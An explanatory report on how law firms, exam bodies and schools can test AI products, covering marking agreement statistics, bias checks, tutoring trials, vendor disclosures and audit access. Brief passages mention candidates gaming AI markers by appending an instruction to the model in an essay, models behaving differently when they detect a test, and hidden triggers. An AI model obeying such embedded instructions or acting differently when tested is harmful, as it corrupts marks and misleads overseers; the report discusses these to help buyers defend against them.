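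Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only groups, compared with 64 to 89 per cent of the groups with images. A firm that types its questions avoids these perception errors, but they can affect a firm that uploads photographs of a damaged flat or an exam body whose scripts are handwritten or contain graphs.

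Text-only users have more reason to worry about the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. When the researchers changed it from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups with 16 right answers fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent for vision. A vendor could lower this setting to save money without changing the model's name, so the firm should ask which setting the product uses and record it with the results.

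The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The questions also required no legal knowledge.

### Steady errors and reasonable differences

A product can give the same wrong answer every time. In the first 30 contracts that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28, and six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on only 25, but just one of those answers was wrong. A buyer who chose the more consistent model would have chosen the one with more errors. Sonnet also gave unanimous answers on 76 of the 93 further contracts, and six of those were wrong. The researchers relied on an existing answer key, so a few of these errors may be disputable. Agreement between repeats is therefore no reason to skip checking a note.

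Some differences are legitimate. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of conflicting answers, the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave the arguments different weight, as the judges had. Contradictions on such questions should not count as errors, so the firm should exclude these questions before calculating a minimum error rate. Every note on an unsettled point should still state that the point is unsettled, whichever side the note favours.

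In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same questions about a scientific paper eight times. Its factual answers scored 0.92 for textual similarity, and its explanations scored 0.55. The lower score might reflect conflicting explanations or the same explanation worded differently. A firm should therefore compare the conclusions, deadlines and authorities in its notes and ignore the phrasing.

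*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people on legal questions than among models, so the firm's trainees might do worse than the product on the same test. But when trainees make different mistakes, a colleague may notice that their notes conflict. If a product always misstates a deadline in the same way, every client with that question gets the wrong date, and colleagues have no conflicting notes to alert them to the error.

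## Evidence needed before a model marks or tutors students

A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, but an exam candidate has no comparable way to check a mark. A long essay may have several defensible marks, and the candidate never sees how the examiner or the model chose among them. An exam body that wants to use a model therefore has to show in advance that the model's marks are good enough to count.

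### The rule in England

Ofqual does not let exam bodies use AI as the only marker of a student's work, and told all of them this in September 2023. Ofqual (2024) explained that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. It also thought that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how a model awards marks could make results unfair. It took a precautionary view because England's exam bodies issue about 11 million certificates a year, and people's jobs and university places depend on them.

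Better testing could address worries about bias and inaccuracy, but it could not satisfy the requirement for human judgement. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications to the centres that teach its courses. Even if an AI performed perfectly in tests, an exam body would need Ofqual to change that definition before using it as the sole marker. The rule does not cover programs that only apply marking criteria fixed by human experts, because Ofqual does not count them as AI.

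Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, and its summary now mentions productivity and growth as well as risk. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual as saying that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The ban on using AI as the sole marker therefore appears to stand, although Ofqual is now more open to other uses.

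The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology providers, wants exam bodies to move faster on AI. Its response, *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, points out that human examiners tire, drift and disagree, which is why exam bodies already use double marking and moderation. It argues that the question is whether AI can improve marking within those processes, not whether AI is perfect.

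This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection from a model, but it also means that the model should be compared with the whole marking process, not with a single examiner. Williamson cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure (2021), who argues that institutions build procedures around the known weaknesses of human reasoning. Exam bodies train examiners, standardise their marking and monitor it during the exam season. They designed these safeguards to catch human mistakes, and a model may make different ones.

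### What an exam body can know about each kind of system

"AI marking" can mean several things. Williamson compares four kinds of system. The first is the older engine that calculates a mark from features its designers chose.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked answers | Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | General language model given a mark scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
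| Can experts fully interpret how it produces a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it use only relevant features? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can the exam body specify all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
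| Could it learn examiners' biases from their marks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it bring in biases from other text? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The general language model is the most attractive of the four, but exam bodies know least about it. The other three have to learn from answers that people have already marked, and these are scarce in England because exam bodies there rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. A general model needs only a mark scheme and perhaps a few examples. If those examples reflect an examiner's bias, the model could presumably copy it, so the "No" in its column is not a guarantee. Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which models trained to mark a single essay question tended to do better than general ones.

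An interpretable engine can also mark badly. One that awarded marks for the number of long words, for example, would be easy to understand but unfit for use. Williamson treats testing as the only way to establish the reliability of all four kinds. The test should start from scanned scripts, because most candidates in England still write by hand, and a marking model can't give credit for a word that the handwriting recognition software misreads.

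### What agreement with examiners measures

Evidence for a marking system usually starts with how often it agrees with human markers. The e-Assessment Association cites a project with more than 91 per cent agreement with moderated benchmark marks, across tens of thousands of responses. If there were 30,000 responses, fewer than 2,700 would be disagreements. The association does not say how many marks apart these were, and a model that is often ten marks out is much more worrying than one that is often one mark out.

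Quadratic weighted kappa takes the size of disagreements into account. Plain kappa, which Magesh and colleagues used to compare their graders, treats all disagreements alike. The weighted version squares the gap between the two marks, so that a two-mark gap counts four times as much as a one-mark gap:

QWK = 1 − (sum of squared gaps observed) / (sum of squared gaps expected by chance)

The chance figure assumes that both markers award each mark as often as they really did, but without regard to which answer they are marking. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are invented results for 100 answers to a question worth two marks:

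| Examiner's mark | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The examiner and the model agree on 80 answers and differ by one mark on the other 20, so the observed sum of squared gaps is 20. Chance would produce 50 one-mark gaps and 12.5 two-mark gaps, for a sum of 50 × 1 + 12.5 × 4 = 100. The score is therefore 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. If all 20 disagreements had been two-mark gaps and the totals for each mark had stayed the same, the observed sum would have been 80 and the score 0.20, although agreement would still have been 80 per cent.

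The score also depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the examiner and the model each gave one mark to 80 answers, no marks to 10 and two marks to 10. With the same 20 one-mark gaps, the chance sum would fall to 40 and the score to 0.50. A vendor that tests its model on candidates of widely varying ability can therefore quote a higher score than the same model would get in a more uniform class. ETS, an American testing organisation, says in its guidelines that such measures have no single acceptable threshold and that each exam body has to justify its own.

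Drawing on the ETS guidelines, Williamson also warns about comparing a model's disagreements with examiners to those between two examiners. Two examiners differ because of personal quirks, but a model may differ from examiners systematically. Suppose a model marks a 20-question paper and is one mark out on a fifth of each candidate's answers. If it is too generous as often as it is too harsh, a candidate's total will typically be wrong by about two marks, but if it is always too harsh on a certain kind of candidate, each of them will lose about four. Williamson cites Newton (2023), who observes that the public tolerates random marking errors more readily than bias.

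### The argument that has to hold

In assessment, validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use the marks. Agreement with examiners shows at most that a system can predict their marks. It might do so from an essay's length and range of vocabulary, since longer and more varied essays are often better. Williamson quotes Dorsey and colleagues (2024), who say that high correlations are possible "even when humans and machines focus on different features".

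A fuller argument for using the model's marks would run like this:

1. The marks reflect the skill named in the syllabus, and not length or style.
2. They are accurate for these questions and these candidates.
3. The same answer would get the same mark on another day.
4. Equally good answers get equal marks, whichever group the candidate belongs to.
5. The marks stay accurate when candidates know that a model is marking.
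6. Candidates can challenge a mark, and the exam body can correct mistakes.
7. Universities and employers can therefore rely on the marks as they rely on examiners' marks.

#### The right skill

Ofqual's conditions require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a script. Williamson notes that without further evidence, nobody could tell whether a model had marked only the first half of an answer. An exam body can test for this without looking inside the model by replacing the second half of some good answers with irrelevant text and having the model mark them again. If the marks don't fall, the model was probably not using the second half. The exam body can also pad essays with sentences that add nothing, which should not raise the marks.

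Such tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Williamson describes a proposal by Ferrara and Qunbar (2022) to accept a system as valid if "significant portions" of its features are explainable and relevant, and it marks at least as accurately as examiners do. This is more achievable than full transparency, but nobody has settled how large a portion is significant. It's also hard to see how to apply the proposal to a general language model, which has no list of features to inspect.

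#### Accuracy and stability

A marking model's accuracy is usually measured against examiners' marks, so the evidence for the model is generally no stronger than the evidence that the examiners mark accurately. This matters more for a history essay than for a one-word chemistry answer, because the essay's "definitive" mark is often just the most senior examiner's.

A system that marks one exam paper accurately may not do so on the next. Schneider and colleagues (2023), whom Williamson cites, recommend checking a short-answer marking system on every new exam. They admit that this requires people to mark answers to the new questions, which removes much of the benefit. If an exam body checked 300 answers to each of 40 questions, examiners would have to mark 12,000 answers. That much marking is easier to justify for tests that set similar tasks to similar candidates year after year. Automated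 essay scoring is well established in two such tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the TOEFL test of English.

The language-model studies that Williamson reviews reach mixed conclusions:

| Study | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Henkel and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 can match expert markers on short answers and could be useful for low-stakes assessment |
| Kortemeyer (2024) | AI can give meaningful feedback on open-ended answers but might not be ready for high-stakes marking |
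| Tate and colleagues (2024) | Not recommended for high-stakes marking or as a replacement for teachers' evaluation |
| Casabianca and colleagues (2024) | Evidence too weak to report GPT-4's marks unless combined with human marks or those of e-rater, an established scoring engine |

Current models may well mark better than those studied. An exam body would still need figures for its own exam papers, because the studies' results differ partly due to the tasks they tested.

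To check that marks are stable, the exam body can have the model mark the same scripts several times, as the law firm did with its repeated questions. Turning down the randomness setting may not make the marks steadier, since Tate and colleagues found that it made them more variable for some models and some groups of students. The exam body also needs a contract that stops the vendor from changing the model between the trial and the end of marking.

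### A fault that 98 per cent agreement can hide

Suppose 1,000 candidates answer a question and 100 of them have dyslexia. The model gives 20 of those 100 one mark too few and marks everyone else as the examiners did. Overall agreement with the examiners is 98 per cent, but agreement for candidates with dyslexia is 80 per cent. Quadratic weighted kappa would not reveal the problem either. It would be above 0.99 if marks on the question had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of two marks.

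RM, a company that develops marking technology, built an engine that at first penalised misspellings harshly. The team had not expected this, and it would have been unfair to candidates with dyslexia or dyspraxia. RM changed the model so that an understandable answer was enough. The original behaviour might have been correct in an exam that assesses spelling, so an exam body can't judge whether marking is fair until it has decided which skill it is assessing.

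To find such faults, the exam body can subtract the examiner's mark from the model's for each candidate and average the differences within each group. In the dyslexia example, the average is −0.2 marks for the group and zero for everyone else. Johnson and Zhang (2024) made this comparison, then a second that adjusted for essay quality. The second is necessary because a model may mark all excellent essays too harshly. A group with many excellent writers would then appear to suffer from bias, even though the model treated equally good essays alike.

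Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to score essays without giving it any examples, and to predict each writer's race or ethnicity. They found differences between the predicted groups, and concluded that GPT-4o was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than an essay's score. The features that helped the model predict ethnicity also seemed to be linked to the unfairness, but Johnson and Zhang could not identify those features. GPT-4o is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how large such differences are today. It does show that taking names off scripts may not be enough, because the writing itself can carry information about the writer.

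Comparing a model's marks with examiners' marks misses any bias the two share. If examiners mark down a regional dialect, a model trained on their marks could match them exactly for every group and still be biased. Rewriting the dialect in standard English, as in the earlier test of regional phrases, can expose shared bias if the model and new examiners both mark each version.

Group checks also require data that exam bodies may not have, such as which candidates are dyslexic or speak another language at home. As with the law firm's deadline questions, the exam body should sample extra scripts from small groups instead of relying on a random sample alone.

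### Gaming and appeals

Candidates may write differently once they know that a model is marking. Lottridge and colleagues (2023) compared an older scoring engine with engines based on BERT, an early language model from Google. The BERT engines more often gave undeservedly high marks to shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language. Newer models may be harder to fool in these ways, but teachers and tutoring companies have a strong incentive to find new ones. A candidate might learn to write in a bland style that the model favours, or add an instruction to the model at the end of an essay.

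To test whether candidates can raise their marks without improving their answers, the exam body should tell at least some trial candidates that a model is marking and, ideally, reward those who find a way. A trial can't measure this if candidates believe that a person will read their work. The exam body would have to repeat the exercise after the system goes live, since new tricks spread.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls it a basic principle that students can challenge their marks and secure a review, and warns that explanations of AI marks may be unreliable, unavailable or difficult to interpret. An examiner can correct a single mark without an explanation by marking the script again, but the explanation matters for finding out which other students the same fault affected.

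If one examiner marks badly, the exam body can re-mark that examiner's scripts, but a model may have marked every script. Williamson asks whether an exam body that finds an inappropriate mark it can't explain would have to re-mark all the responses. In the dyslexia example, if only 5 of the 20 affected candidates appealed and the exam body re-marked only their scripts, the other 15 would stay marked down. The exam body should therefore decide before results day what number or pattern of successful appeals would lead it to re-mark a whole group or the whole entry.

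Students may oppose AI marking even when the evidence for it is good. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" to academics using AI in marking. Williamson argues that candidates can legitimately expect an expert to judge their work because the exam system has led them to expect this. An exam body might satisfy its statisticians and still lose candidates' confidence, which is part of what gives a qualification its value.

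### Where the model sits in the marking process

The evidence an exam body needs depends heavily on what it lets the model decide. Ofqual supports research into using AI to check examiners' marking. The main alternatives differ as follows.

| Design | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model marks alone | Every step of the argument, to a high standard | Ofqual's rules forbid it |
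| Model marks, examiners check a sample | Nearly as much, plus proof that the checks find faults | One unexplained fault may mean re-marking everything |
| Model marks, examiners review every mark | Proof that examiners overrule wrong marks | Examiners may be swayed by the model's mark, and the exam body saves little time |
| Model and examiner mark separately, another examiner settles differences | Proof that this improves the final marks, for every group | The exam body still pays for full human marking |
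| Examiners mark, model picks answers for a second look | The share of real errors it finds, and its false alarms in each group | Errors that it misses remain |

The model from the dyslexia example would be unacceptable as a sole marker but could do little harm as a separate second marker. Its marks would differ from the examiner's on exactly the 20 answers it got wrong, and another examiner would check each one. If the exam body averaged the two marks instead, each of the 20 candidates would still lose half a mark.

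A model that only checks examiners' marks can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose examiners mark 10,000 answers and get 5 per cent of them wrong, and the model flags 60 per cent of the wrong marks and 4 per cent of the right ones. Senior examiners would then review 300 wrong marks and 380 right ones. If they had picked 680 answers at random, they would have found about 34 errors. The exam body can measure this benefit without knowing how the model chose the answers. It should still check whether the model flags one group's answers more often, because reviewers who trust the model too much could then lower that group's marks.

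The project that the e-Assessment Association cites used another design, in which the model referred responses to human reviewers when its confidence was low. This saves more time, but it works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Williamson also raises a fairness problem, since a model and an examiner apply slightly different standards to anything that isn't a matter of fact. Two candidates with equally good essays could get different marks because the model referred only one of them to an examiner. The association's 91 per cent figure does not settle either point, but the agreement rate among the responses that the model did not refer, broken down by group, would help.

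Some qualifications leave the marking to the school or college. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide for centres that do their own marking, tells assessors that they remain fully accountable for marks and feedback even when they use AI tools. But a teacher with a class of 30 can't produce the evidence described above. The awarding body is much better placed to test a tool once and tell its centres what they can use it for.

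### Testing a tutor by what students learn

A tutoring product is in one respect easier to assess than a marking model. There is no independent measure of the right mark for an essay, but a school can measure what students have learned with a test that the tutor had no part in setting or marking. A randomised trial can then evaluate the tutor without anyone needing to know how the model works. Researchers choose at random which students get the tutor and compare the two groups' test results. With enough students, the groups will be similar at the start, even in ways that nobody measured, so a clear difference at the end is good evidence that access to the tutor caused it.

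Three such trials reported conflicting results in 2026. Researchers usually express the effect in standard deviations so they can compare tests with different scales.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June) | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
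| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* (August) | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October) | Access to a tutor in courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

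If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student down to about the 36th. Google DeepMind equates its result with more than a year of typical progress, which implies that students in that setting normally gain less than 0.26 standard deviations in a year. In a school where students progress faster, the same gain might amount to less than a year of progress. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor may also have widened the gap between them and their classmates. Because Google was testing its own product, a replication by an outside team would be valuable.

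Students in the Tennessee trial seldom used the AI tutor. The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a school simply makes such a tutor available, but much weaker evidence of what the tutor does for a student who uses it regularly. If one student in ten used it and gained 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain across all students would be only 0.03, which a trial could easily miss. Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because students who choose to use a tutor are probably keener than the rest.

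The university result is the most worrying of the three and the hardest to interpret. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves. Final grades also depend on how instructors mark, so it would help to know whether the students also did worse on a common exam. The trial can show that access to the tutor lowered grades but not why, and a university would need to know why before it could fix the problem.

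The results of the three trials fit the idea that AI tutors work when a teacher leads the sessions, but the trials also differed in country, age group, product and measure of success. To test the idea, researchers would have to give the same tutor to similar classes and randomly choose which classes had teacher-led sessions.

A tutor can also harm some students even when average scores improve. A trial with 2,000 tutored students would probably miss a harm that affects one student in 5,000, such as a dangerous reply to someone in distress. Higher test scores don't show that the tutor's explanations were all correct either, since students may have learned enough from the correct ones to make up for the errors. Schools still need staff alerts and checks on samples of the tutor's replies.

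If the vendor has replaced the model since a published trial, a group of schools that is buying the tutor anyway can run its own trial. It can draw lots to decide which students start in the autumn and which in the spring, then test all of them before the spring group starts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Sierra Leone, it would need about 230 students in each group. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need nearly 1,600 in each group. If it draws lots for whole classes instead of individual students, it would need more students, because those in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

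## Getting evidence from vendors and outside auditors

A school that has measured how much its pupils learn from a tutoring product can rely on the result only while the vendor keeps running the same model. The school can't reliably determine from tests which model the vendor is running, which documents the product searches, or what faults the vendor already knows about. It has to ask the vendor, and it has the most leverage before it signs a contract.

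| Request | What a good answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Which published tests might apply | Whether the product will still run that version next month |
| Data sources | What the product searches and how current it is; whether the vendor trains on customers' requests | What the model learned from its training texts |
| Test results, with methods | How the product did on the vendor's questions | How it will do on the buyer's |
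| Known failures | Where staff need to be most careful | Failures nobody has noticed |
| Incident history | How quickly the vendor spots problems and tells customers | Incidents it missed |
| Notice of changes | When to test again | Changes that the vendor's own suppliers don't announce |
| Logs | What the product received, retrieved and produced | Why the model gave that answer |
| Right to test and publish | That the buyer may check the other answers | The results, until somebody runs the tests |

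A contract can require the vendor to disclose everything on this list, while disclosure laws cover only part of it. The buyer should press for the exact model version, the settings and the name of the company whose servers run it, because an answer like "It runs on GPT-6" identifies only a family of models.

An empty incident list could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking, so it helps to ask how the vendor would notice a problem. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. A vendor whose product used that model could have had an incident without changing anything itself.

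### What developers publish

A vendor that didn't train its own model may answer some requests by sending the developer's system card. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven of the companies published safety measurements, and six compared new versions with old ones. OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 gives scores for separate categories of unsafe content. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages.

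None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one the company tested. The GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't state which of these it tested. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version and states that it tested the final release, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions. Such confirmation is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check later that it is identical.

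Developers also define similar measures differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report how much reading a model's written reasoning helps a monitor. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic defines and measures this in its own way, which makes it hard to compare the companies' scores.

A buyer can also consult the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped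 with the tests it reported. An exam body would need to know this before trusting a model's score on past papers.

The fall from 58 to 40.69 probably exaggerates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to meet. They also scored some companies for the first time. Part of the decline is real, though, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but it isn't direct evidence that its model works well.

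Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee much disclosure about its training either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 requirements for disclosing how developers first trained them. Fully open source or reproducible releases met 16 on average, but those that published only the weights met about 5. A public body that wants a checklist could start from *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark that scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act.

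Even a perfect system card would cover only the model. The vendor adds its own instructions, a search system and often filters, and the model's developer has tested none of these. Suppose a model answers 98 per cent of tenancy questions correctly when it has the relevant court judgment, but the vendor's search finds that judgment only 90 per cent of the time. If the model is always wrong without the judgment, the product will answer about 88 per cent of questions correctly (0.98 × 0.90).

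The company that hosts a model can also change how the model behaves. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own service, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default. These filters could matter to a criminal law firm whose files describe assaults. Hosts can also store the weights less precisely to save money, which can affect the answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

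### Contract terms for changes, logs and testing

A company can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies in *Silent Updates* offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document how to request a fixed one. Only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. Eight keep public release notes, but these cover launches and prices much more reliably than changes in behaviour.

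The buyer can ask the vendor to use a fixed version of the model, give perhaps 30 days' notice before replacing it, and keep the old version running while the buyer repeats its tests. The vendor may not be able to keep it for long, because model developers retire old versions. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. The buyer should also ask for the retirement date and check that it falls after the exam season or school year.

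The contract should state what the vendor's logs contain and how long the vendor keeps them. A useful log records the request, the passages retrieved, the model version, the settings, the answer and the time. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and candidates have 60 days to appeal, the exam body could lose the evidence before it receives an appeal.

Permission to test needs to be in writing because the standard terms are often unclear. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so outright, by forbidding use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five prohibit building competing products, and those clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking. A law firm that tests a research tool isn't building a competitor, so the count may overstate the obstacle for ordinary customers. But companies do enforce such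 clauses. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under one in July 2025, and reporters named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Permission to publish is also worth requesting, since published results can save other schools from repeating the work.

### How much an auditor can see

When a vendor offers an independent audit instead of answers, its value depends heavily on what the auditor could examine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these access levels:

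| Access level | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Test sets and hand-written attempts to make the system fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | More efficient searches for failures |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, run remotely without copying the weights | Tracing internal calculations; retraining the model to expose dormant abilities |
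| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, with no limits on method |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four, and an auditor can have it without seeing the weights.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures and hidden triggers. With queries alone, they also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. When auditors do find a fault, queries reveal little about its cause. The paper adds that a finite number of good answers cannot guarantee that a failure never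 occurs.

The paper uses sycophancy as an example. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries can only supply examples in which it didn't. Showing that nothing in the model's internal values distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence, but the paper acknowledges that methods for showing this are still imperfect.

Most of these points concern rare or deliberately triggered failures, so they matter less to a firm that wants an average error rate on its own work, which it can measure by querying the system. Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through restricted remote tools or on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors do.

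### Two audits by a language model

When Google lobbied the EU on the AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but two studies from November 2026 give it some support.

In the first, from *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict who would die within a month. In one network's training data, they lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65, as if some deaths at home had gone unrecorded. That network predicted odds of dying for these women that were about a fifth of those predicted by a network trained on accurate records. Liu and Yang asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to find groups whose predicted risk did not fit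 their other characteristics.

| What the auditor could use | Found the biased group | False alarms on the accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculator and the weights | 3 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculator and predictions only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra with the weights but no calculator | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A purpose-written search program with predictions only | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

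Access to the weights made no measurable difference once GPT-6 Astra could calculate. Three successes in three runs are weak evidence, since the true success rate could be as low as 44 per cent, but a related task gave the same result. Liu and Yang planted relationships between inputs and risk in networks of up to 38,401 weights. GPT-6 Astra with a calculator recovered them in all 27 runs with access to the weights and all 12 without.

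The second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used real records from a large stroke trial. Liu and Yang trained eight models and made three flawed copies of each. Each copy either underestimated the risk for one group, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or made the risk jump at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions and without being told which ones had planted flaws.

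GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the three misses were all on the same model. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real that was too small to pass, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

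In all but one of the successful runs, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first. This ranking is less useful to a real buyer, who doesn't know whether there is a serious flaw to find. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem listed wasn't found in the model. A hospital would have to check each report against the model before acting on it. Liu and Yang tested access to the weights on only two clean networks, so we can't tell from the study whether it would have helped to find the flaws.

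These results may not carry over to language models. The biased network had 11 inputs, nine of them yes-or-no. An auditor could test every combination of those nine, at ten ages and ten values of the remaining input, with 51,200 queries, which a computer can run in moments. But a twenty-word question with a thousand possible words in each position has 10⁶⁰ versions. A language model's answers can also be harder to check, because a person has to judge whether a paragraph of legal advice is right, while a program can compare numerical predictions. In addition, the planted flaws were large and simple, and in the second study the prompt named the kinds of problem to look for.

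The studies support asking for query access to a small prediction model, such as one that estimates which pupils are likely to drop out, but they are weak evidence against Casper and colleagues' argument about language models.

### Questions that need deeper access

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, match individual tests to the access they require. For a law firm or an exam body, the main questions divide roughly like this:

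| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How often is it wrong on our work? | Queries |
| Does changing a name change the mark? | Queries |
| Did the filter or the model block this answer? | Separate access to each, or logs |
| Where do our confidential documents go? | System records and contracts |
| Did the model train on our past papers? | Training data; token probabilities give weaker evidence |
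| Does the marker use a candidate's sex that it has inferred from the essay? | Internal values, so that the auditor can remove that information and see whether marks change |
| Does a hidden phrase trigger different behaviour? | The model's internals, and a search could still miss it |

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so results from queries alone are less reliable. Most buyers, though, could answer more of the open questions from documents and records, which are much easier for a vendor to provide, than from the model's weights.

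### How an audit can mislead

An accurate audit can still mislead a buyer. A vendor that chooses the audit criteria may pick ones it knows the product will meet. For example, it could pass a data security audit and advertise the product as "independently audited" when nobody had checked the product's legal answers.

Vendors can also choose which results to publish. Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly tested unreleased and proprietary systems themselves and disclosed methods and results selectively. Suppose 4 per cent of the notes a product writes contain an error. An auditor who grades 100 notes has about a 9 per cent chance of finding no more than one error. If the vendor commissions five such audits and publishes only the best, the chance that the published audit shows no more than one error rises to about 37 per cent. The right to withdraw from the Vals AI test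 creates a similar problem.

The audited version may also differ from the one customers use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers tested three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and 11 of the 24 services they checked failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 per cent of medical exam questions right through Google but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers chose popular resellers, and their results don't show how common the problem is among established vendors. The results are still a good reason to ask a small vendor whether it buys access from the developer or an authorised host.

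A buyer who receives an audit report should find out who chose the criteria and when, what access the auditor had, which version was tested, and whether the auditor could have published a bad result. The vendor should also state in writing how many other audits it has commissioned.

### Detecting a changed model

A deployer can check for unannounced changes by asking the same questions at different dates and comparing the answers. Because answers vary by chance, it has to compare whole sets of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between two sets like this:

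distance = similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

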